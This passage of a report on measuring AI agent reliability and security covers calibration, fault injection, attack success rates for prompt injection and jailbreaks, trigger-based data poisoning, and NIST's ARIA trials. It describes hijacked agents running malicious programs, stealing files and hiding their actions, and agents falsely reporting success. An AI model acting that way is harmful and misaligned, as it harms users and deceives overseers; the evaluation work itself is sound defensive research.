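One published example shows how hard it is to reword a question without changing its meaning. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One reworded version mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. The automatic clean-up removed formatting debris and very short versions, but would not have caught this. A rewording that makes a task easier can make an agent look more robust than it is, so a person should read at least a sample of the versions before testing.

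When the instructions were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer service request has only a few valid actions however the customer phrases it, whereas an agent on the open web may read a reworded question slightly differently, start a different search and build on the misunderstanding. If so, a company can't assume that an agent that copes with rewording in a structured booking system will also cope with it in open-ended research.

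Format changes did much less damage. The researchers renamed database fields, wrapped replies in an extra layer and turned "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM", and most models scored close to 1. These changes are mild, and the tests did not include a database migration or a new version of a tool's interface. On GAIA, the format changes also altered the questions, for example by adding "please" and writing a date in words, so the two kinds of disturbance overlap there.

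### Whether an agent's confidence is useful

An unreliable agent is easier to manage if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They grouped the tasks into $B$ bins by confidence and calculated calibration as

$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\right|$$

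Here $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks fall in bin $b$, $\bar y_b$ is the share of them the agent solved, and $\bar c_b$ is its average confidence in them. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks and solves 45 (75%), and is 60% confident on another 40 and solves 20 (50%). The weighted gap is $0.6\times0.15+0.4\times0.10=0.13$, so the calibration score is 0.87.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which results to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success.

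Calibration was poor at first but improved noticeably in recent models, with the Claude family ahead. On τ-bench every agent was severely overconfident, and only newer Claude models showed a modest improvement. On GAIA the agents were better calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination was weaker. On τ-bench, for most models, sending the least confident results to a person would have worked no better than sending random ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. On GAIA, discrimination had not improved noticeably over time and had worsened in some of the newest models. An organisation that plans to have its agent refer difficult cases to staff should therefore test, on its own tasks, whether the agent is less confident in those cases.

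Errors in the test can also distort these scores. Princeton University pointed out in a comment to NIST that an agent looks overconfident if it confidently solves a task but the answer key is wrong. Predictability improved for almost every agent after the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks.

### How often agents break rules, and how badly

GPT-4o read the record of each task and looked for rule violations, such as changing a booking the customer hadn't asked to change. The safety score is 1 minus the risk, where risk is again the chance of a violation times its average severity.

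Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 5% of tasks, always at severity 0.25, and another does so in 1.25% of tasks, always at severity 1.0. Both get a safety score of $1-0.0125=0.9875$, though the first might send badly formatted replies while the second deletes customer records. Averaging safety with the other dimensions would hide the difference further. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average hides rare, severe violations. They treat safety as a separate limit that an agent must meet. But the safety score is already an average, so a limit should apply to severe violations on their own.

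The severity scale also makes the worst violations look too mild. It has only three weights: 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Under the judge's instructions, exposing personal data scores 6 to 8 out of 10, which becomes a weight of 0.5. Destroying data gets a weight of 1.0, only four times that of a minor error, though it could easily cost 10,000 times as much. An organisation that uses this method should replace the weights with its own estimates of loss.

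The most recent leading models broke rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, and most violations were of low to moderate severity. The basic test runs each of its 26 tasks five times, which gives 130 conversations per model, far too few to estimate the rate of a violation that happens once in 1,000 conversations.

### How far the overall trend depends on the metrics

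The study's main finding is that reliability rose much less than accuracy over two years of model releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Reliability is the equally weighted average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues call these design choices subjective and invite users to weight the metrics differently.

The choice can matter a great deal, as two invented agents show:

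| Metric | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Consistency of actions | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Consistency of resources | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Robustness to format changes | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Predictability | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **Overall score, weighted as in the study** | **0.75** | **0.80** |
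| **Average of outcome consistency and rewording only** | **0.63** | **0.78** |

The newer agent improves by 5 points on the study's weighting and by 15 points for an organisation that cares only about getting the same correct result however a customer phrases the request. Tool faults and format changes make up two-ninths of the overall score, and most real models already scored close to 1 on both, so that part had little room to rise.

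Other parts of the score rise with accuracy almost automatically. If an agent's average accuracy is $A$, its outcome consistency can't be lower than $(2A-1)^2$, which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy and 0.81 at 95%. The study measures overall predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent whose confidence always equals its average accuracy scores 0.76 if it is 60% accurate and 0.95 if it is 95% accurate, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Rising accuracy should have raised these scores, which makes the small change in the overall score more surprising.

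These effects work in opposite directions, so the exact size of the gap between accuracy and reliability doesn't mean much. The low outcome consistency is firmer evidence, because it is a single metric that doesn't depend on weighting. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but the agents they tested were far from perfect. They used one set of agent software for each benchmark, and the same models could give different results with other software.

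The reliability an organisation needs depends on who acts on the output. An assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be useful if a person reviews every suggestion, but the same failure rate would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds by itself.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Accuracy can stay the same while the errors become more harmful. Suppose a model classifies a medium-risk borrower correctly in 90% of runs and as high risk in the other 10%. After a change of wording, it is still correct in 90% of runs but classifies the borrower as low risk in the rest. A lender using the model would then make some bad loans instead of turning away some good customers.

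Garcia-Lorite and Merino, whose borrower and music album experiments appeared earlier, compare the whole distribution of answers to catch such changes. They run a prompt many times, each time in a fresh session, and group the replies that mean the same thing. The share of runs that gives each answer forms the baseline. They then change one thing, run the prompt again, and measure how far the shares have moved. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

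$$D_{\text{TV}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of answer $i$ before and after the change. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. For the borrower it is $\frac12(0+0.1+0.1)=0.1$, even though accuracy hasn't changed. They also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has the same range and reflects how much can be inferred from a single answer about which version of the prompt produced it.

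Neither measure shows whether a change is good or bad. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino added the user's age to the album question, the model's top answer changed from *The Dark Side of the Moon* to *Abbey Road* between the ages of 60 and 70. It may be sensible for a music recommendation to change with age, but a credit decision that did so would need investigation.

The method can also test whether an instruction works. When the user first said that they didn't like *The Dark Side of the Moon*, the share of runs in which the model recommended it fell from 90% to zero at the lowest randomness setting, and to 4% at the two higher settings. At the highest setting, the baseline was 82%, so the instruction removed about 95% of the unwanted answers. Saying "I don't like Pink Floyd" worked less well, and the model still recommended the band's album in about 18% to 24% of runs. A company that tells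 its assistant never to recommend a certain product could test that instruction in the same way.

Small distances may be due to chance, because two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly. With 50 runs each and a true split of 88% to 12%, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.05. Garcia-Lorite and Merino label a change in an answer's share as a shift when it exceeds 0.06, but chance alone would produce a change that large in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. A tester can measure this noise directly by comparing two sets of runs of the unchanged prompt. More runs reduce the noise and reveal rare answers. After the user's complaint about the album, 50 runs at the highest setting produced seven different albums and 300 runs produced eleven.

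Grouping replies is another source of error. In one test, 50 replies used 27 different wordings but all named the same album. Garcia-Lorite and Merino grouped them by hand, which is easy for album titles but much harder for advice or summaries.

### Long conversations

Most of these tests start each run afresh, but users often rely on information they gave several messages earlier. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's results suggest that splitting information across even two messages can matter. In their main tests, the user complained about the album in a separate message before asking the question. When they put the complaint and the question in one message, or supplied the complaint in a file, the model never named the album in 300 runs at the highest randomness setting. A tester who puts everything into one prompt may therefore overestimate how well an application follows instructions from earlier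 in a conversation.

Survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study how long patients live or machines last, offers a way to measure longer conversations. The tester records the turn at which the system first contradicts itself and estimates the chance of a first contradiction at each turn. If that chance is $h_j$ at turn $j$, the share of conversations still consistent after $t$ turns is

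$$S(t)=\prod_{j=1}^{t}(1-h_j)$$

If conversations have a constant 2% chance of becoming inconsistent at each turn, 82% are still consistent after ten turns and 67% after twenty. If the chance rises to 6% after turn ten, only 44% are still consistent after twenty. A test that stopped at turn ten would give the same result in both cases.

Pan and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Li, Krishnan and Padman that applied this analysis to conversations in which the other party deliberately put the model under pressure. Abrupt changes of meaning sharply raised the chance of an inconsistent answer, and the statistical model could give a warning before the first inconsistency appeared. Because the pressure was adversarial, the rates can't be applied to ordinary customers, but the same analysis would work on their conversations.

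A tester could ask the maintenance assistant the same 50 questions at the start of a conversation and again after twenty realistic turns. In some conversations, the technician should switch pumps halfway through, to check whether the assistant keeps answering about the first one. Rabanser and colleagues note that existing benchmarks cover sessions of minutes, while some agents now work for hours or days. Over a session that long, small errors in an agent's notes can build up and change what it does later.

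### Injecting faults and timing recovery

A robustness score counts only the tasks that an agent completes despite a fault. Resilience also depends on what the agent does when it can't complete a task. Engineers test both with *fault injection*, deliberately making a tool time out, return an error or send back bad data.

Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of tool calls, and most models scored close to 1, but the published pseudocode suggests that few of these faults reached the agent. The software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability $0.7\times0.5\times0.3=10.5\%$, so the agent sees a fault in only about 2% of calls. In a task with ten calls, it would see no faults about 81% of the time.

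The faults were also mostly easy to notice. 90% were timeouts, error messages, rate limits and lost connections. The other 10% were truncated, malformed or empty data, which an agent could mistake for a real answer. These affected about one call in 480 after the retries. For example, an agent that reads an empty search result as "no such booking" may tell a customer that their flight doesn't exist.

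The simulated timeouts were also unrealistically safe. In the pseudocode, a tool that reports a timeout has never carried out the action, so retrying is harmless. In a real payment system, a refund may go through but its confirmation get lost, and an agent that retries then pays the customer twice. τ-bench checks the final state of the database and could detect a double refund, but the simulated timeouts would never cause one. For all these reasons, the high fault scores are weak evidence of resilience.

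Even a harsher test would need to record more than the share of tasks completed. Imagine that two agents each complete 90 of 100 tasks normally, and each completes 80 when a tool fails partway through every task:

| Outcome when a tool fails | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task correctly | 80 | 80 |
| Stops safely and reports the problem | 17 | 4 |
| Stops and leaves a half-finished change | 2 | 6 |
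| Reports success, but the result is wrong | 1 | 10 |

Both agents have a fault robustness of $80/90=0.89$. Agent A usually leaves a clear problem for a person to solve, while agent B leaves 16 cases of damaged or wrong data, ten of which may go unnoticed.

Pan and colleagues treat recoverability as a dimension of its own. They suggest measuring whether the system can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, how long detection and recovery take, and how often a rollback (a return to an earlier correct state) works. A test of the refund agent could go as follows:

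1. Run each task without a fault and record the correct final state of the database.
2. Run it again and cause one fault at a chosen point, including just after a refund has gone through.
3. Record when the agent or a monitor first reports the fault, and what the agent does in the meantime.
4. Restore the tool and see whether the agent finishes the task, or whether staff can undo what it did.
5. Compare the final database with the correct one and record how long it took to get there.

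Average recovery time can mislead if it leaves out runs that never recover. If nine of ten runs recover in two minutes and the tenth never does, the average of the nine is still two minutes. A better measure is the share of all runs that recovered within a set limit, here 90% within five minutes.

Fault tests also deliberately make failures far more common than they are in use, because waiting for natural faults would take too long. The results for each type of fault must then be weighted by how often that fault occurs in use. If a tool fails during 2% of real tasks, agent B's ten silent errors per 100 faulty tasks become about one silent error per 500 real tasks.

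Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Tan and colleagues (2026) that injected faults into the web traffic between an agent and its tools. Reliability depended on both the model and the implementation surrounding the agent. Pan and colleagues also report that fixed rules combined with a monitor that tracks the sequence of actions can support quick rollback, but identifying the type and location of a fault from the logs is still difficult.

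Engineers can test some kinds of recovery without the agent making a mistake, by deleting a copy of the database, restoring it from the backups and timing the work. At PocketOS, a test like this would have exposed the flawed backup arrangements before any agent had access to the system.

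## Attack tests: measuring security

Fault injection imitates accidents, but attackers search for the rare input that does harm. Even a large random sample of real requests is poor evidence of security, so testers use people or programs to attack the system, a practice known as *red teaming*, and count how often the attacks succeed.

### What a security test must state

The count means little without a *threat model*, a written description of the attack that the test represents, including what the system must protect, who attacks it, what they can see and change, how many tries they get, and what counts as success. For a refund agent, the attacker might be a customer with no inside knowledge who can send 20 messages and succeeds if the database ends up with a refund that company policy forbids. The result would not apply to attacks by an employee who has read the agent's instructions.

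The test cases also have to match the attacker's goals. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread ten political requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. They judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless, yet a model that answered all ten would have looked completely insecure.

Three terms recur in these tests. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. If an agent obeys them and does something harmful, the attacker has hijacked it. *Data leakage* occurs when a system discloses information it should protect. In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from or the documents it searches. The three overlap; for example, an injected instruction can cause a leak.

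Leakage rates depend on how the attacker reaches the system. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 competition with 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 7.8% of the time when the attacker talked to the agent directly and 29.8% of the time when the attacker worked through outside material. Leakage also depends on the software around the model. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by Hofer, Fischer and Baader, describes a test by the security firm Snyk in which an HR assistant's tools will return any employee's salary, and the only safeguard is a written instruction not to request other people's. The test measures whether the model follows that instruction. A company could also build a permission check into the tool, which would prevent the model from receiving those salaries and therefore from leaking them.

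Poisoning is harder to measure from outside. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that degraded a medical model's answers by corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training text. Some poisoned models misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, so they can pass an ordinary accuracy test. An organisation that rents its model can't inspect the training data, but it can check who can add or edit documents in its own library.

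### How success depends on the number of tries

The *attack success rate* is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, under a stated attacker and a stated number of tries. When attackers get several tries, testers usually report the share of goals that they reach at least once. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

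$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a $1-0.99^{100}=63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. A system that resists 99% of attacks is therefore a poor defence against someone who can keep trying without penalty.

Real tries are not independent, for two main reasons with opposite effects. Some targets are much harder than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one, and the next try is less likely than average to succeed. Attackers also learn from their failures and copy what works, which makes later tries more likely to succeed.

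We can compare the formula with published test results. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five hijacking tasks, each repeated 25 times on an agent running a 2024 Claude model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, a security firm. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.

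| Model | One try | Several tries | Several tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38% and 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

In every row the formula overestimates the attacker's success. Differences between targets could explain this. Suppose that attacks never succeed on 37% of the test cases for Opus 4.5, and that each try on the others succeeds 7.5% of the time. The expected success rates are then 4.7% after one try, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other explanations would fit three numbers equally well. If this one is right, defenders should find out which cases are vulnerable and what they have in common, because the average rate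 describes neither group.

### Official hijacking tests and a public competition

CAISI's average of 57% covers five tasks with very different consequences. In one, the hijacked agent sends a harmless email to a stranger; in another, it runs a malicious program; in a third, it steals the user's largest files and demands a ransom. The agent often ran the malicious program, which could allow many further attacks. It stole the files much less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring that result because the harm would be so large.

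Gray Swan later worked with government institutes and AI developers to run a larger test as a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Each attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, attackers eventually succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not uniformly more secure, so a buyer can't infer security from a high benchmark score.

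These rates depend heavily on how success is defined. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only 8.5% counted as successes under the concealment rule. Concealment matters when a user who noticed the attack would undo it, but much less when the agent has already sent the money. The rates also depend on whether they are calculated from attempts or submissions. Participants could try an attack first and submit it for judging only if it looked promising, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

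Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers rarely do. But the rates also include thousands of failed attempts by people of varying skill, and a real attacker can start with attacks that have already worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. The 0.5% rate is therefore far too low an estimate for an attacker who has obtained one of these attacks.

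### Figures for current models

In July, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model and its tests. Schneier on Security quotes benchmark results from Anthropic in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score.

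Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a newer comparison that keeps its test items private and takes its attacks from public competitions. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Differences this large should affect which model an organisation chooses, but the gap between 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.3% for Argon should not. Since the system card's 2.0% would have put Opus 5 first, either the tracker doesn't include Opus 5 or its test differs from the one in the system card.

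A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks can also be misleading, because attackers who adapt to a particular model succeed much more often. CAISI measured a success rate of 11% for the strongest existing attack and 81% for the strongest one that red teamers developed for the model under test. Fixed lists also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the common robustness tests can no longer distinguish between the company's latest models. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model to look for new attacks.

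The same caution applies to a score of zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the $3/n$ rule puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 2.3%. This limit doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

Results for one model can also vary widely between applications. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with added safeguards. An organisation building an application that operates a computer would learn little from the coding result.

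### Why rates from different studies don't compare

Attack success rates from studies with different threat models measure different things, and a larger sample won't make them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old treatment by its three-year rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 chances to produce a harmful reply to each request, and the second had one. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent tries would succeed 98% of the time, so the higher figure doesn't show that the first method is better. The researchers also sent unaltered requests to a small Llama model 50 times each, with its randomness set high. The model gave at least one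 harmful reply to 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, though with a different grader. Much of the apparent power of such methods may come from the number of tries.

The choice of grader can affect the measured success rate even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods for getting models to answer requests they should refuse. One method had a 96.0% success rate when any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when an LLM judge checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to this method and found that 31 merely repeated the request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns that apparent progress from one study to the next can depend on the choice of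 grader.

More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 3% of safe replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. If an attacker gets 100 replies and all are safe, there is a 95% chance that the judge will mark at least one as harmful and the attack will be counted as a success. Testers therefore need to measure the judge's accuracy on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the worst of many replies.

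Researchers can also choose which result to report. Most attack methods have settings, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for reporting the gap between the best setting's success rate and the average, and the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. For example, ten settings might average 15%, with a best result of 40%, and together succeed on 70% of the requests. All three numbers are correct, but an attacker who can try every setting would succeed on 70% of the requests.

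System cards have the same problem. VentureBeat put the security disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta side by side and found that they differ in ways that prevent a quick comparison. A fair comparison would use the same scenarios, attackers, number of tries, safeguards and grader for every system. An organisation choosing between two models can do this itself by putting both into its own application and having the same people attack each one.

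### Why a success rate is not the chance of being attacked

Every rate in this section is conditional on someone attempting an attack. If 2% of attacks on an assistant succeed, a company that faces one attempt a year should expect one successful attack in 50 years, while a company that runs the same assistant and faces 10,000 attempts a year should expect 200 successful attacks a year. Both companies would get the same security test result, so each also needs an estimate of how many attempts to expect before it can calculate its risk.

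Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low attack success rate is a meaningful risk for an agent that processes thousands of outside inputs a day. The rate applies only to inputs that contain attacks. If an agent reads 5,000 emails a day and attacks succeed 0.5% of the time, it would be hijacked 25 times a day only if every email were hostile.

Counting past attempts doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers choose their targets. They prefer systems that are weak or that control money or valuable data. Improving a defence can therefore reduce both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Both can rise overnight if somebody publishes an attack that works. An operational profile describes customers reasonably well because customers don't change their questions to make the assistant fail.

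### Measuring the attacker's cost

Some of these difficulties disappear if testers measure how much effort an attack takes instead of how often it succeeds. Hofer and colleagues argue that testers can measure this effort, even though nobody can prove that an LLM will never produce a dangerous output. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where, roughly, a system is more secure if the best known attack on it needs more computing.

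Suppose each try costs an attacker €2 and succeeds 1% of the time, independently. The expected cost of a success is then $€2/0.01=€200$. On average, the attacker would lose money pursuing a false refund of €50 but profit from pursuing a payment of €5,000. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1% raises the expected cost tenfold to €2,000, but the €5,000 payment is still worth attacking. The success rate alone isn't enough to judge the defence, because it doesn't account for what the attacker stands to gain.

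Cost also has weaknesses as a measure of security. The first success may cost €200, but if the same attack then works half the time, the next success costs about €4. A tester should report the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of reusing it. Another weakness is that some attackers act out of spite or curiosity and don't compare costs with gains.

A more serious objection is that a test can find only an upper limit on the attacker's cost. If red teamers needed €200 to get in, they may have missed a cheaper route, and the defender needs to know the cheapest. Cryptographers face the same uncertainty, but they can draw on decades of public attempts to break the same cipher. An LLM may be replaced within months, before anyone has studied it for long.

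Hofer and colleagues still publish success rates, measured with an automated attacker that stops when it succeeds or runs out of budget. They acknowledge that a stronger attacker or a bigger budget could raise the rates. The same runs could also measure cost if testers recorded how much the attacker had spent at each success. Testers could then report the share of goals reached for under €10, €100 and €1,000, and list the rest as costing more than the budget.

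## Trials of whole applications with human users

Most people who use an application aren't attacking it, but they can still get bad results from a good model when they leave out facts, misunderstand replies or ignore correct advice. Testers have to watch people use the whole application to find out how often this happens.

### The three levels of NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) combines tests with and without people. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (NIST, 2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses set prompts to confirm what an application can do, red teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary conditions. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications.

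Each application took on one or more of three scenarios, in which harmless tasks stood in for more serious risks:

| Scenario | Task | What breaks the guardrail | Risk that it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Revealing a spoiler, or holding back harmless information | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences | Including a forbidden ingredient, or holding back food information that the user asked for | Harmful bias and other risks of personalisation |
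| Pathfinder | Help to plan a trip | Stating false travel information with confidence | Confident false statements in general |

Testing with plot spoilers in place of private data lets members of the public take part safely, but it limits the conclusions the results can support. A filter that catches spoilers may not protect salaries or medical records.

There were only 16 set prompts: three for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. Seven of the eight meal prompts asked how to make Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, first with no conditions and then with conditions such as catering for a vegetarian, avoiding nuts for someone with an allergy or spending under $50.

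Red teamers tried to make the applications break their guardrails, then reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, how much effort the attacks had taken and how obvious the violations were. Knowing how obvious a violation was helps in estimating risk, because a user who notices it may be able to avoid the harm.

Field testers used the same applications without being told to cause trouble. In the meal scenario, they asked for food that suited their own diets and continued until they had what they needed. They then rated the application's accuracy and helpfulness, and said whether it had ignored their dietary restrictions and how likely they were to cook the meal. The last rating records an intention, which may differ from what they later cooked.

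### Counting the violations

Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot. NIST reports their judgements on guardrail violations in two sets, calibrated and non-calibrated. In annotation work, calibration usually means annotators first compare their decisions on shared examples so that they apply each question the same way.

In the calibrated set, annotators found a violation in 49 of 267 judgements, or 18%. The non-calibrated set contains 185 judgements of "yes" (a violation), 445 of "no" and 111 of "unable to determine". In another 223 cases, the annotator didn't reach the question because of an earlier answer. The violation rate in this set is 29% if only definite answers are counted, 25% if "unable to determine" is included, and 19% across all 964 judgements. Annotators who reached the question couldn't decide in 15% of cases, even though they could read the whole dialogue.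 An automated grader would encounter the same unclear cases, and if it had to choose between "yes" and "no", its results wouldn't show which cases were unclear.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary use, because the dialogues include red teaming, in which people were trying to cause violations. A pilot with more red teamers would probably have produced a higher figure. The percentages are also based on counts of judgements, which outnumbered the dialogues, so some dialogues count more than once.

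### The Contextual Robustness Index

NIST combines the annotators' labels and the testers' questionnaires into a Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Despite the name, a higher score means more risk, on a scale from 0 to 10. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain the structure behind it, a *measurement tree*. Individual answers are at the bottom of the tree, and each level above summarises the one below by a stated rule. The pilot report gives results for three applications, each on a different task:

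| Application and task | Set prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Meal Planner's score is easy to reproduce. For the set prompts, annotators answered five questions about basic functionality, the quality of the response, guardrail violations, out-of-date information and the usefulness of the dialogue. The score for this level is the average of the five:

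$$\frac{9.00+7.00+5.33+4.24+5.95}{5}=6.30$$

For field testing, the annotators' seven scores average 3.56. The users' five scores have a median of 2.03, and the average of those two numbers is 2.80. The final step takes the highest of the three levels:

$$\max(6.30,\;3.39,\;2.80)=6.30$$

Greenberg and colleagues confirm that the rule at this step is the maximum. An average would have given 4.16.

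Using the maximum stops a good result in one kind of test from cancelling a bad result in another, which is sensible when a single weakness can do harm. But it also means that most of the evidence can change without affecting the combined score. For example, Meal Planner's red-teaming score could fall to zero or rise to 6.2, and its combined score would still be 6.30.

Taking the maximum also favours whichever result chance has raised the most. If all three levels had a true score of 3 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest would average about 3.8. Errors tend to be larger in small samples, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that Meal Planner's high scores on set prompts come from small samples. The least precise part of the test may therefore have determined Meal Planner's combined score.

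The same application scored 9.00 for basic functionality on set prompts and 1.88 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for such a gap: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the model handles single automated prompts badly, or the prompts don't resemble real use. The first reason probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because annotators also judged the field-testing dialogues, and their average on the same five questions was 2.84, compared with 6.30 for set prompts. The wording of the set prompts suggests the other two reasons. Several begin like replies in a conversation ("Actually, this is what I meant") and would make little sense if the application received each one separately.

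The lower steps of the tree have problems as well. In Meal Planner's field tests, superfluous information scored 7.42 and guardrail violations 2.50, and the average weights them equally. An application that gives too much information can therefore look as risky as one that suggests nuts to somebody with an allergy. TV Spoilers got its combined score from field testing, where the users' median was 5.00. Users gave it 0.0, the best possible score, for whether it had revealed spoilers. They thought it unhelpful and incomplete, which are real faults, but the scenario was meant to detect spoilers. NIST plans to explore weighting the questions.

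NIST warns that comparing the three columns of scores is not meaningful, because each column covers a different application doing a different task. Greenberg and colleagues add that the index doesn't yet account for measurement uncertainty, and the trees are based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. Using the maximum as the combined score also makes comparison harder, because Pathfinder's comes from red teaming, TV Spoilers' from field testing and Meal Planner's from set prompts. The individual scores are more useful than the combined one, because they show a developer what to fix. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run such evaluations.

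### A randomised trial of medical advice

Every field tester in the ARIA pilot had an application to use. Without a comparison group, the pilot can't show whether people would have done better or worse without an application. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 1,298 adults in the UK that included a comparison group.

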